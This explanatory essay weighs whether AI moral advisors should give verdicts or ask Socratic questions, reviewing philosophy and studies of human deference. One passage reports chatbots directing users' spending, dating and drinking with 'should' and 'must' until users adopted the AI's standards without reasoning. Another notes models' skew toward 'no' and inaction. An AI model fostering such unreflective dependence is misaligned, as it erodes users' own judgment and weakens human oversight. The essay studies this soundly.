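# Verdicts or prompted reflection: how AI can support human moral judgment

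## What verdicts, prompted reflection and independent judgment are

An artificial moral advisor is any AI system that people use to help them make moral decisions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) lists proposals ranging from software that corrects a user's biases to Socratic conversation partners and machines that take over moral decisions altogether. In practice, the advisor is now usually a general-purpose chatbot. When someone brings it a moral question, it can state what would be right or ask questions that help the person work out an answer. Which is better depends on whether people judge better with the help and whether the judgment is still their own afterwards.

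### Five replies to one question

A hospital pharmacist finds that a colleague has dispensed ten times the intended dose of a drug. A nurse noticed before the patient took any. The colleague is normally careful, has had a bad month, and has asked her to let it go. Hospital rules tell staff to report near misses. She explains all this to a chatbot and asks whether she should file a report. The chatbot could reply in at least five ways:

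1. A bare verdict: "Yes, report it."
2. Reasoned advice, which is a verdict with the arguments for it: "Report it. The next patient may not have a nurse who checks, and the hospital can't fix a confusing label it never hears about. Tell your colleague first, so that it doesn't come as a shock."
3. Balanced considerations without a verdict: "A report could prevent a repeat, and the rules ask for one. On the other side, nobody came to harm, your colleague trusted you, and a report during a bad month could do real damage."
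4. Questions only: "What would you want a colleague to do if the mistake had been yours? Is it the report that bothers you, or filing it behind someone's back?"
5. A delayed verdict: the chatbot first asks what she thinks and why, and gives its own view only after she has answered.

A bare verdict and reasoned advice both tell the pharmacist what to do. Balanced considerations and questions leave the answer to her. Both are called prompted reflection here, meaning help that asks a person to state, examine or compare reasons. A delayed verdict prompts reflection before telling her what to do.

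Real replies don't always fit neatly into these categories. "Could you live with yourself if the next patient died?" is phrased as a question but pushes the user toward an answer almost as strongly as a verdict would. A list of considerations can favor one side by giving it four points and the other only one.

Jon Rueda, then a doctoral student in moral philosophy, contrasted two ways AI could support moral judgment in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023). Some AI models, he said, learn a user's values and then recommend the best course of action. He preferred a Socratic assistant, a proposed AI that would improve the user's moral judgment by asking questions. It would point out weaknesses in an argument but never tell the user "You should do that." No company had built one commercially at the time.

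Reasoned advice consists of a recommendation and the reasons for it, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a values questionnaire and used the scores to build three AI advisors for each person. The first recommended the option that the person's values favored, but for reasons the person ranked lower. The second argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. Across eight everyday dilemmas, participants asked to pick an advisor to consult chose the one with their reasons but the opposite recommendation 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the one that matched on both.

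The researchers used questionnaire scores to infer which option each participant favored, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation that was meant to oppose their view. Still, when someone reports liking or following an AI's advice, we don't know whether the verdict or the argument appealed to them.

### What makes a moral judgment good

When a question has a right answer, the quality of a judgment is its accuracy. Parts of the pharmacist's problem are like this, because the rules either require a report or they don't. But thoughtful people disagree about what she owes a colleague who has asked her to keep quiet, and researchers have no answer key for scoring judgments about that.

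Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of whether a judgment is right. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an analogy to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Researchers therefore use substitutes for accuracy, and each of the five common ones has a flaw.

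Consistency across equivalent cases is the easiest to test. We can ask the pharmacist whether she would report a colleague she disliked for the same mistake, and whether she would report herself. If her answers differ and she can name no relevant difference between the cases, her judgment is faulty. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a person who always covers for colleagues, whatever the danger, is also consistent.

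Resistance to irrelevant framing is a similar measure. A researcher rewords a choice and checks whether the answer changes. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes" and favored inaction over action. The problem is that someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant. No serious moral theory makes the right answer depend on whether the question calls for a yes or a no. But many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and they would not call it a bias to treat action and inaction differently.

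A good judge should also respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. In one experiment, Landes and colleagues had a chatbot support its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons, or obviously absurd ones. This kind of test comes closer than the consistency tests to what people mean by good judgment, but the researchers have to grade the arguments beforehand, and they can do so without controversy only when the arguments are very strong or very weak. Someone who rejects an absurd reason may still be unable to tell a good reason from one that is only well worded.

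Range of considerations means how many of the relevant features a person notices. The pharmacist who thinks of the next patient, the colleague, the nurse and the hospital's procedures seems to do better than one who thinks only of the rules. But a person can notice many features and still miss the one that matters.

The last substitute is to ask experts to rate the answers. Experts' ratings reflect their own moral views and may also reflect how well an answer is written. The study by Kilov and colleagues, which used lay people rather than experts, shows that even quite broad agreement among raters can mean less than it seems to.

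The researchers broke moral competence into five skills: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgment, and noticing what information is missing. Six language models and a group of lay people worked through 12 published vignettes, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. For each vignette, the researchers picked the best of four to six human answers to use in the comparison. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

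On average, 72% of the raters sided with the majority. With eight raters per comparison, coin tosses alone would put about 64% on the majority side. The paper's simulation confirmed that the raters agreed more than chance would predict, but this level of agreement is a weak basis for ranking one moral answer above another.

They then wrote new scenarios in which the morally relevant details lay among irrelevant ones, as they do in life, and several models became significantly worse than people at finding them. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of that generation, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But it still shows a limit of testing people or machines on tidy vignettes, where the writer has already picked out what matters. An AI that seems to improve judgment on tidy cases may not help a pharmacist who has to notice for herself that the label was confusing.

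### Two meanings of independence

In the personal sense, people judge independently when they hold a view for reasons they have weighed themselves. The opposite is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about how bad moral deference is. In the statistical sense, people judge independently when their errors are not copies of the AI's errors.

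A person can have either without the other. If the pharmacist checks each argument in the reasoned advice against what she knows of the ward, and comes to agree for reasons she could defend to her colleague, she is personally independent. But if the advice overlooked, say, that this hospital uses near-miss reports to punish staff, and she did not think of it either, she has made the same mistake as the chatbot and everyone else who found the argument convincing.

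A second pharmacist never uses AI and does whatever the head of department says. The chatbot doesn't cause his errors, so he is statistically independent of it, but he hasn't weighed anything himself.

The statistical sense matters most when one judge is meant to check another. Suppose the chatbot and the pharmacist, working on her own, each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1% of the questions, and every other error produces a disagreement that somebody can look into. If she copies the chatbot, both are wrong on 10% of the questions, and there are no disagreements to look into.

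This arithmetic works only when the right answers are known. On contested questions, researchers can still measure how far people's answers converge on the AI's, but not how much of that convergence is shared error.

### Why a change of mind proves little

Many experiments on moral advice measure whether people change their answers after hearing it, but a change can have different causes. If the pharmacist meant to keep quiet and now means to report after talking to the chatbot, she may have grasped a point about future patients that she had missed, or she may have followed the chatbot because it sounded sure of itself. She may also have weighed its argument carefully and accepted it even though it was bad, in which case she judged poorly but didn't defer. Or she might have changed her mind by the weekend without the chatbot.

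People often give a different answer when asked the same moral question again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated the same six sacrificial dilemmas (cases that pit harm to some people against the rescue of others) twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of them gave a different rating the second time, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Those who crossed it typically moved about half the length of the scale. The ratings were about as stable as those in other studies that asked people moral questions twice, so these dilemmas do not seem to produce unusually unstable answers. Most advice experiments leave only minutes between the two answers, which presumably allows less drift. Even so, if 14% of people reverse their judgment after talking to an AI, that is little evidence that the AI changed their minds unless people in a comparison group without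 the AI reverse less often.

People can also defer and reason at the same time. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who talks you out of buying a mountain bike for a flat, paved commute. You may change your mind partly because the reasons are good and partly because you trust the friend. Comparing your opinion before and after the conversation cannot separate these two influences, but varying one factor at a time can help separate them. If the same advice persuades more when it seems to come from a more credible advisor, or if a bare recommendation persuades as much as one with reasons attached, then deference probably explains some of the effect.

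Keeping the same view doesn't show whether someone judged independently either. The pharmacist may have kept hers after weighing every argument, or she may not have listened. She may also have stopped thinking because the chatbot agreed with her from the start.

### How often people ask AI for moral advice

Surveys seldom cover moral advice specifically. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans in 2025 how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. They report correlations but not the overall share of people who did so. People who often sought moral advice elsewhere also sought it more often from chatbots, which suggests that AI is adding to their other sources of advice more than replacing them.

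Figures for personal advice are easier to find. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 15% of Americans had used AI for personal advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broad category that includes amusing themselves. Of this group, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. They make up about 14% of internet users, close to Quinnipiac's figure. The 53% is based on 1,000 respondents, with a margin of error of 3.68 points (Rainie and Husser, 2026). In the UK, the Oxford Internet Institute found that 31% of regular users turn to AI for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions.

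Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do. Ethics was one of nine topics, and four others (health, career, relationships and money) made up 76% of the requests. But conversations were counted only under their most prominent topic. The pharmacist's question could easily have been counted under career, so the ethics category would understate how much moral advice people seek.

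*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) counts dilemmas more directly, using a sample of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, an older public collection of chatbot conversations. Only 92 sought personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. This is a low estimate because it leaves out dilemmas that come up later in a conversation or during another task. Together, these figures suggest that moral questions make up a small share of what people ask AI, but that a sizable minority of people ask them.

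People use the answers in very different ways. Some users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described stepping back from their first emotional reaction and thinking an ethical question through more carefully. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by contrast, documents conversations in which an AI told people what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating or drinking. The users kept asking for permission, replied "you're right", and often adopted the AI's standards without moral reasoning of their own. The examples in these papers don't show how common either pattern is. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 39% of American users thought they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, though the question covered all kinds of answers.

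People who oversee AI systems must decide whether a system has behaved acceptably. This is often partly a moral judgment, and they may well ask another AI for help. If an overseer simply adopts that AI's answer, whether from moral deference or from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), the overseer's approval does not provide a second check.

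## The view that AI should give moral verdicts

The case for verdicts starts from how people treat expert advice on other subjects. When a doctor says that a mole has to come off, most patients accept it without being able to judge the evidence themselves, and nobody thinks less of them. Some philosophers see no reason to treat moral questions differently. Their argument goes like this:

1. It is reasonable to accept a doctor's word on a medical question, because the doctor is more likely to be right.
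2. Some people are also more likely than others to be right about moral questions, or at least about some of them.
3. Everyone has a duty to lower the risk of wronging other people, as long as other things are equal.
4. So a person who might wrong someone, and who can consult a more reliable judge, has good reason to accept that judge's verdict.

The argument applies to AI only if the AI is more reliable than the person asking. The philosophers who developed the argument didn't defend that premise. They were writing about friends and human experts, years before people took moral questions to chatbots. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that machines can have it.

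### Why defer on a moral question?

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that some people judge moral questions better than others, and that we rely on this whenever we ask for advice. In one example, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl in class or bullying her. If it is bullying, she ought to step in. She knows that people go easy on their friends, but she doesn't know how far off her own judgment is. If she tries to correct for it, she may overreact to harmless jokes, so she does better to ask someone without her bias.

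Sliwa's other reason for deferring to someone is that they may be more skilled at moral judgment. Telling a fair arrangement from an unfair one may be like reading an X-ray, where a doctor who has seen many images can tell a meaningless blotch from a sign of disease. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at judging fairness than an only child. Taking such a person's advice can also help someone learn, as when a junior doctor asks a supervisor.

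Both reasons seem to apply to AI. A chatbot isn't friends with the pharmacist's colleague, and its training text describes far more moral disputes than anyone could live through. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who calls the moral reasoning of language models "way better" than the average person's. But a chatbot usually gets only the user's side. If the pharmacist's loyalty leads her to describe the error as a trivial slip, the chatbot's verdict will rest on her biased account.

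One objection is that people who ask for advice want facts or reassurance and aren't deferring. Sliwa answers with the example of an engaged couple who consult a friend about whether to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. The couple may know that the parents would gladly pay and still be unsure whether it is fair to ask, so the information they lack is moral. But they might treat the friend's answer as one consideration among several, so the example supports asking for a verdict more clearly than it supports deferring to one.

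The duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing comes from Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. Enoch argues that if a moral expert is more likely than we are to get the answer right, deferring can be admirable and sometimes morally required. Suppose that the pharmacist would decide wrongly in 20 of 100 cases like hers, and her advisor in 10. She would halve her wrong decisions by following the advisor every time. If she relied on her own judgment instead, the 10 additional wrong decisions would harm patients and colleagues.

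Even Howell (2014), who criticizes moral deference in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that deferring may almost always be right when someone can't learn a moral fact independently without a substantial burden. He maintains only that reaching the same knowledge without deferring would have been better.

Deference can still seem strange. Sliwa describes a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. She thinks we are disturbed by his ignorance of something so obvious, not by his taking the friend's advice. Enoch's explanation is that moral judgments usually come with emotions about the particular thing that is good or bad, such as the child's danger, and a person who knows only that an expert calls an act wrong may lack those emotions. Critics also object that deference doesn't bring understanding.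 *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that this is a reason to keep thinking after hearing an answer, not to refuse the answer.

### An advisor that applies the user's own principles

A harder problem is deciding which expert an AI should imitate. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. An ethicist trained it by rating how strongly four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) bore on each option in a case, and then picking the right option. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories.

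Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, avoid this problem by letting users supply the values. Their proposed advisor would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's principles. Its verdict "you ought to do this" would mean "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

Giubilini and Savulescu mostly use examples of small decisions. A shopper who cares about animals wants eggs from hens that really range free, but has no time to investigate farms and chooses by the picture on the box. Someone who wants to recycle a cup doesn't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents go. Giubilini and Savulescu think that people constantly fall short of their own standards in this way, because they lack information or because bias and emotion distort their judgment, and that software could make choices that fit those standards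 better.

Few people could write down their moral theory, so the advisor would ask users what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. It could rank options by how well they fit those rules. A Catholic who didn't know how Church teaching applied to a case could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. A panel of experts would also build basic limits into every version, such as never recommending theft or killing. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that these limits would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where theft or killing is justified.

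They argue that such an advisor would increase people's autonomy by helping them live by their own values. Users could also learn from advice they disliked. For example, the advisor might recommend that a utilitarian (someone who thinks we should do whatever produces the most good overall) give half her income to charity. She could decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all.

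This proposal requires less of AI than the argument from expertise does. The advisor has to get the facts right and draw the right conclusions from a user's principles, but it doesn't have to know which principles are correct. This works well in the egg example but less well for the pharmacist, who cares about both patients and loyalty and doesn't know how much weight each deserves here. If the advisor asks her for the weights, she has to do the hardest part herself. If it infers them from her past answers, it may reproduce the bias that made her want advice. If it chooses the weights for her, its verdict no longer simply applies her own values.

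### Time, third parties and direct questions

A more practical argument for verdicts is that people often have little time. The pharmacist may have ten minutes before her shift ends, and a series of searching questions could leave her without a decision. Giubilini and Savulescu extend this point to emergencies. During an outbreak, officials have to decide on quarantines quickly, and fear makes unfamiliar diseases seem worse than familiar ones that kill more people. An advisor could estimate the likely spread and recommend the most effective policy that still respects privacy and liberty.

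Another reason for AI to give verdicts is that bad decisions often harm other people. There is a good case for letting adults make their own mistakes when only they will suffer. But if the pharmacist wrongly keeps quiet, the next patient may get the overdose, and it won't help that patient that the pharmacist thought the matter through for herself.

Withholding an answer can also be disrespectful. A friend who has a clear opinion but answers every question with another question seems evasive. A company that designs its chatbot to hold back a verdict because working it out would be good for the user is being paternalistic, because it overrides what an adult has asked for in order to improve her. A user who wants questions can ask for them. But this argument doesn't show that an AI should always give a verdict, since "I can't tell" may be the honest answer when the considerations are closely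 balanced or important facts are missing.

### How people rate AI moral advice

All these arguments depend on the AI's verdicts being good. A bad verdict delivered in ten seconds saves time but may harm the next patient.

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Dillion and colleagues that compared GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. In the study, 900 people rated the advice that each gave on 50 ethical dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. The researchers concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The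 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, however, told Scientific American that people should view such studies with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of students. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In this version, 286 American adults first compared the quality of ten pairs of short passages explaining whether and why an act was wrong, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The researchers chose the best passages by 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, and used GPT-4's first answer each time.

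Participants rated GPT-4's passages higher than the student's on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The advantage was moderate. Across the ten pairs of passages, participants sided with GPT-4 about two more times, on average, than with the student. The questions were also easy, covering acts such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint and eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, so the ratings are better evidence of how well GPT-4 explained a judgment than of whether it would get a hard one right.

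GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer than the students'. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified it more than half the time, and 70% mentioned word choice or length as a difference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the high ratings to style.

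Style probably doesn't explain everything. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model and had it answer 20 newer dilemmas from his column in the same style. In their first study, members of the public, business students, and a panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics judged the answers without knowing who had written them. People who rated single answers found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful, and people who saw both preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose GPT-4's in 55.5% of their comparisons, but only 11 experts made comparisons, too few to rule out chance. In a larger study that also hid the source, people preferred GPT-4's answers 53.7% of the time overall. The researchers caution that readers were still judging the substance of the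 advice and the quality of the writing together.

The same experiments offer a hint that people like a clear verdict. In four dilemmas, participants who read both answers chose the AI less often than those who chose between a human and an AI advisor without seeing any advice. In these cases, Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract. But the four dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest, so the directness of his advice may not explain the difference.

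People can also rate a doubtful advisor highly. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, collected answers from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, which were already old at the time. The models distinguished more sharply than people did between harming someone at a distance, such as by diverting a runaway boxcar, and harming them by hand, such as by pushing them in front of it. Yet the 230 raters preferred the models' justifications in the hands-on dilemmas. Philosophers disagree about whether that distinction matters, so the models weren't necessarily wrong, but the raters' preference doesn't show that they were right. The journal version, *A moral Turing test*, appeared in August 2026 and used the same models.

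### Tests of moral skill, including newer models

Kilov and colleagues came closer to testing reliability, because their raters judged separate skills. On published vignettes, their results imply that GPT-4o's answer would beat a lay person's about 58% of the time at finding the morally relevant features. For their second experiment, they used GPT-4o to rewrite unpublished stories without morally loaded language, and an expert in moral philosophy chose 12 of them. Another 586 people compared the answers. At finding the relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer would beat a lay person's only about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek's 47%, while GPT-4o and the two other models didn't differ significantly from people. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighing the features, but no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

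This experiment also included professional philosophers, and raters judged them no better than lay people on any of the five skills. Training in philosophy may not improve these skills, which would be consistent with Sliwa's argument, since she thinks moral skill comes from experience with cases. Or lay raters may be unable to recognize better moral reasoning, in which case their high ratings of AI advice are also weak evidence that the advice is good.

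Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They started from MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' answers usually earned only 60% to 75% of the available marks. Zhu and Lazar suspected the test was unfair, because an ordinary answer need not mention every point the model could make. So they asked models to write the lists themselves. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's lists captured 88% of the content of the philosophers' lists, and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89%. When AI models rewrote the 44% of the philosophers' points that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 71% to 89%.

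This suggests that earlier tests underestimated what models know about moral considerations. But Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, captured 86% of the philosophers' content, while Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84%. If a weak model can do so well, the task may be too easy to show which models are good moral advisors. A verdict also depends on weighing considerations correctly, not just listing them, and Zhu and Lazar say that their method can't fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from its own weighing of the reasons.

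### What evidence of reliability would look like

People rate an advisor highly if they like its advice, but it is reliable only if its advice is usually right. Researchers can look for evidence of reliability even on contested questions.

They can begin with the parts of moral problems that do have answers. If an AI misreads the hospital's reporting rule or overlooks the confusing label in the pharmacist's account, its verdict is suspect whichever moral theory is true.

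They can also check whether verdicts change for no good reason. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Such tests can reveal errors without an answer key. Suppose an AI reverses its yes-or-no verdict in 20% of cases when only the labels change. If each question has one right answer, the AI must be wrong on one version of each of those cases, so at least 10% of its verdicts across both versions are wrong.

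A reliable advisor should also be less confident about close calls than about clear ones. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study comparing GPT-4o and an older model with 940 people. The models' ratings of 60 situations correlated with people's, but the models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. If the models were exaggerating, they could make a close call look clear.

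Researchers could test the kind of advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose by asking committed Catholics, utilitarians and others to work through cases with all the facts and plenty of time. They could then check whether an AI given only each person's stated principles reached the same conclusions.

Testing the argument from expertise requires comparing the AI with the person who would otherwise decide alone. Researchers could collect quick decisions from working pharmacists and verdicts from an AI on the same real cases. People with opposing moral outlooks could then say which decisions they would stand behind. They would know how each case had turned out, but not who had made which decision, and they would see no explanations, so that good writing couldn't sway them. If people of each outlook favored the AI's decisions, pharmacists would have a substantial reason to defer to it on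 similar cases.

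## The view that AI should ask questions and leave the verdict to people

Even if an AI passed that test, giving pharmacists good reason to trust its verdicts, some philosophers would want it to withhold them. They think AI should help people become better moral judges, and that following good answers doesn't do that.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that imitates Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs and compared himself to a midwife for their ideas. The assistant would have no built-in list of values. The user would propose an answer, the assistant would examine it, and the user would decide.

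### What the Socratic assistant would do

Lara and Deckers give the assistant six tasks:

1. It checks the facts behind a judgment and points out claims that the evidence contradicts.
2. It asks what the user means by words with several meanings, such as "guilt" or "person".
3. It looks for contradictions and invalid steps in the user's argument.
4. It explains what the main ethical theories imply, and mentions when the user's view departs from common sense or the law.
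5. It warns the user when tiredness, hunger or noise may be affecting her judgment.
6. Once she has decided, it works out how her decision might affect others and helps her carry it out.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, adds a seventh: helping the user imagine how the other people involved think and feel, perhaps through virtual reality. He wants users to understand those feelings, but not necessarily to share them, because pressing users to care about others would impose a value.

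Simpler programs had already tried something similar. One presented the case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time the program asked them whether to grant his request, then showed information that might change their minds.

A Socratic conversation with the pharmacist might go like this. The assistant asks what she is inclined to do. She says she will let it go, because nobody was harmed and her colleague is careful. It asks whether nothing went wrong or the nurse just happened to notice the mistake. She says the nurse noticed. It asks whether she knows why her colleague picked the wrong strength. She says she hadn't thought about it, but the two strengths have almost identical labels. The assistant then points out that her colleague's care doesn't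 make the next patient safe, since another careful person could misread the same label.

The assistant then asks whether she would keep quiet for a colleague she disliked. She admits she probably wouldn't, but this colleague is a friend and he asked her to. The assistant doesn't call that a bad reason. It explains that some ethical theories treat friendship as morally important in itself and others don't, and asks how her silence would look to the next patient who needs the drug. When she asks outright whether she should file the report, it won't say, and asks what is still holding her back. She realizes that she hates the idea of her friend hearing about it from a manager. She decides to talk to him tonight and file the report in the morning. The assistant helps her plan the conversation and suggests that she reread the report after some sleep.

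The assistant withholds only its view of what the user should do. It can still say that a claim is false or that an inference doesn't follow. Some of Lara and Deckers's sample questions are corrections phrased as questions, such as "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?"

### Why they reject other uses of AI

Lara considers people autonomous, or self-determining, when they have examined their values and accepted them as their own, and have the confidence and self-control to act on them. He thinks that the other proposals for improving people's morals with AI fail to strengthen autonomy, and that some weaken it.

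The clearest case of AI giving the verdict is a machine that makes moral decisions for people, who then only have to obey. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory to build into it, and that whichever theory the designers chose would be hard to correct later. For example, a machine built in the early nineteenth century might have kept that period's views on slavery and women.

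They also doubt that a computer could make moral judgments, because they think it lacks emotional sensitivity and can only rely on parameters set in advance. The second reason now looks doubtful, since some of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested on unpublished stories found the relevant features about as well as lay people. But the case for having AI ask questions doesn't depend on AI being bad at ethics.

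A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any options. Lara accepts nudges that make people stop and think, such as a suggestion to wait before acting, but rejects those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people toward a particular view, because they bypass reasoning. An AI could keep adjusting such nudges as it learned about the user, who might never notice.

The hardest proposal for Lara and Deckers to argue against is Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which applies the user's own principles. They object that once the user has supplied her values, she can only accept or reject the advisor's verdict. She doesn't need to see how the verdict follows from her values, and nothing prompts her to question them. If the advisor stopped working, she would judge about as well as she did before using it.

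Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that advice a user dislikes might lead her to revise her principles. Lara and Deckers think this unlikely, since people are reluctant to change their values and may be even more reluctant when a machine they trust has endorsed the result of applying them. An experiment could test this by comparing how often people revise their principles after using an AI that gives verdicts and after using one that asks questions.

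But part of the dispute is about what autonomy requires, which no experiment can settle. A pharmacist might think hard about her weaknesses and conclude that she should follow a good advisor whenever a friend is involved. She has reflected on her values and is acting on them, even if she doesn't work through each case herself.

Lara also admits the practical difficulty that users may not enjoy having their views challenged, just as the people Socrates questioned often became tense and hostile. He hopes users will cooperate if the assistant is clearly not pushing a doctrine, but he accepts that only people who value examining their lives will want to take part. In 2021, he also thought virtual assistants were much clumsier in conversation than a human teacher. Chatbots have largely removed that obstacle, but users may still dislike being challenged.

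### Knowing what is right and understanding why

Another argument for questions comes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that an act is right or wrong from understanding why. Take the moral claim *p*, "I should report this error", and the reason for it *q*, "a report could prevent another overdose". Someone who understands why *p* is true accepts both *p* and *q* as the reason for it, and in the right circumstances can:

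1. follow another person's explanation of why *p* is true;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
4. draw a similar conclusion, *p′*, from a similar reason, *q′*;
5. give *q* as the explanation when someone tells her *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when someone tells her *p′*.

If a reliable chatbot says only "Yes, report it", the pharmacist may know what to do tonight without having most of these abilities. If a doctor misreads a chart next month and nearly operates on the wrong knee, the pharmacist can't work out from that answer whether the new case is similar. Hills thinks that people acquire moral understanding through practice, much as they learn to swim, and that someone else usually can't pass it on just by telling them.

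Hills also thinks that acting well requires acting for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but she denies that his action has moral worth, because he isn't responding to what makes it right. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a drug because her doctor recommended it has a good reason to take it, and Markovits thinks moral advice can supply a good reason in the same way. They disagree about what deserves moral credit, so data on how people use advice won't resolve the dispute.

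A more damaging objection is that people can defer first and understand later. The fifth ability on Hills' list even starts from a conclusion that someone else has supplied. A student can look up the answer to a math problem and then work out why it is correct, and the pharmacist could do the same with a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that what others tell us can itself give us moral understanding when we cooperate with them instead of mainly deferring.

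Hills does not object to advice that people assess critically. She concedes that trusting a reliable person could be a first step toward better judgment, and that some people should simply do as they are told. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

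After these concessions, the argument still counts against a bare verdict, but much less against reasoned advice that the pharmacist checks for herself. The remaining dispute is largely an empirical one about whether people, once they have an answer, go on to work out why it is right or stop thinking. If most stop, there is a good case for making them wait for the answer.

Hills' account may also be too narrow. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. A pharmacist who once made a dangerous mistake may understand her colleague's fear in a way she couldn't have learned from an argument. If so, a Socratic assistant that trains people only in argument would leave gaps in their understanding.

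### Losing the skill

If AI verdicts caused moral deskilling, that would be worse than failing to improve people's judgment, because people would lose ability they already had. The term comes from research on factories, where automated tools made machinists' skills less valuable. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) applies it to soldiers. Following Aristotle, she argues that people learn to judge well by making judgments repeatedly, and that someone without moral skill will fail even with good intentions. If machines decide whom to attack and with how much force, soldiers won't get that practice.

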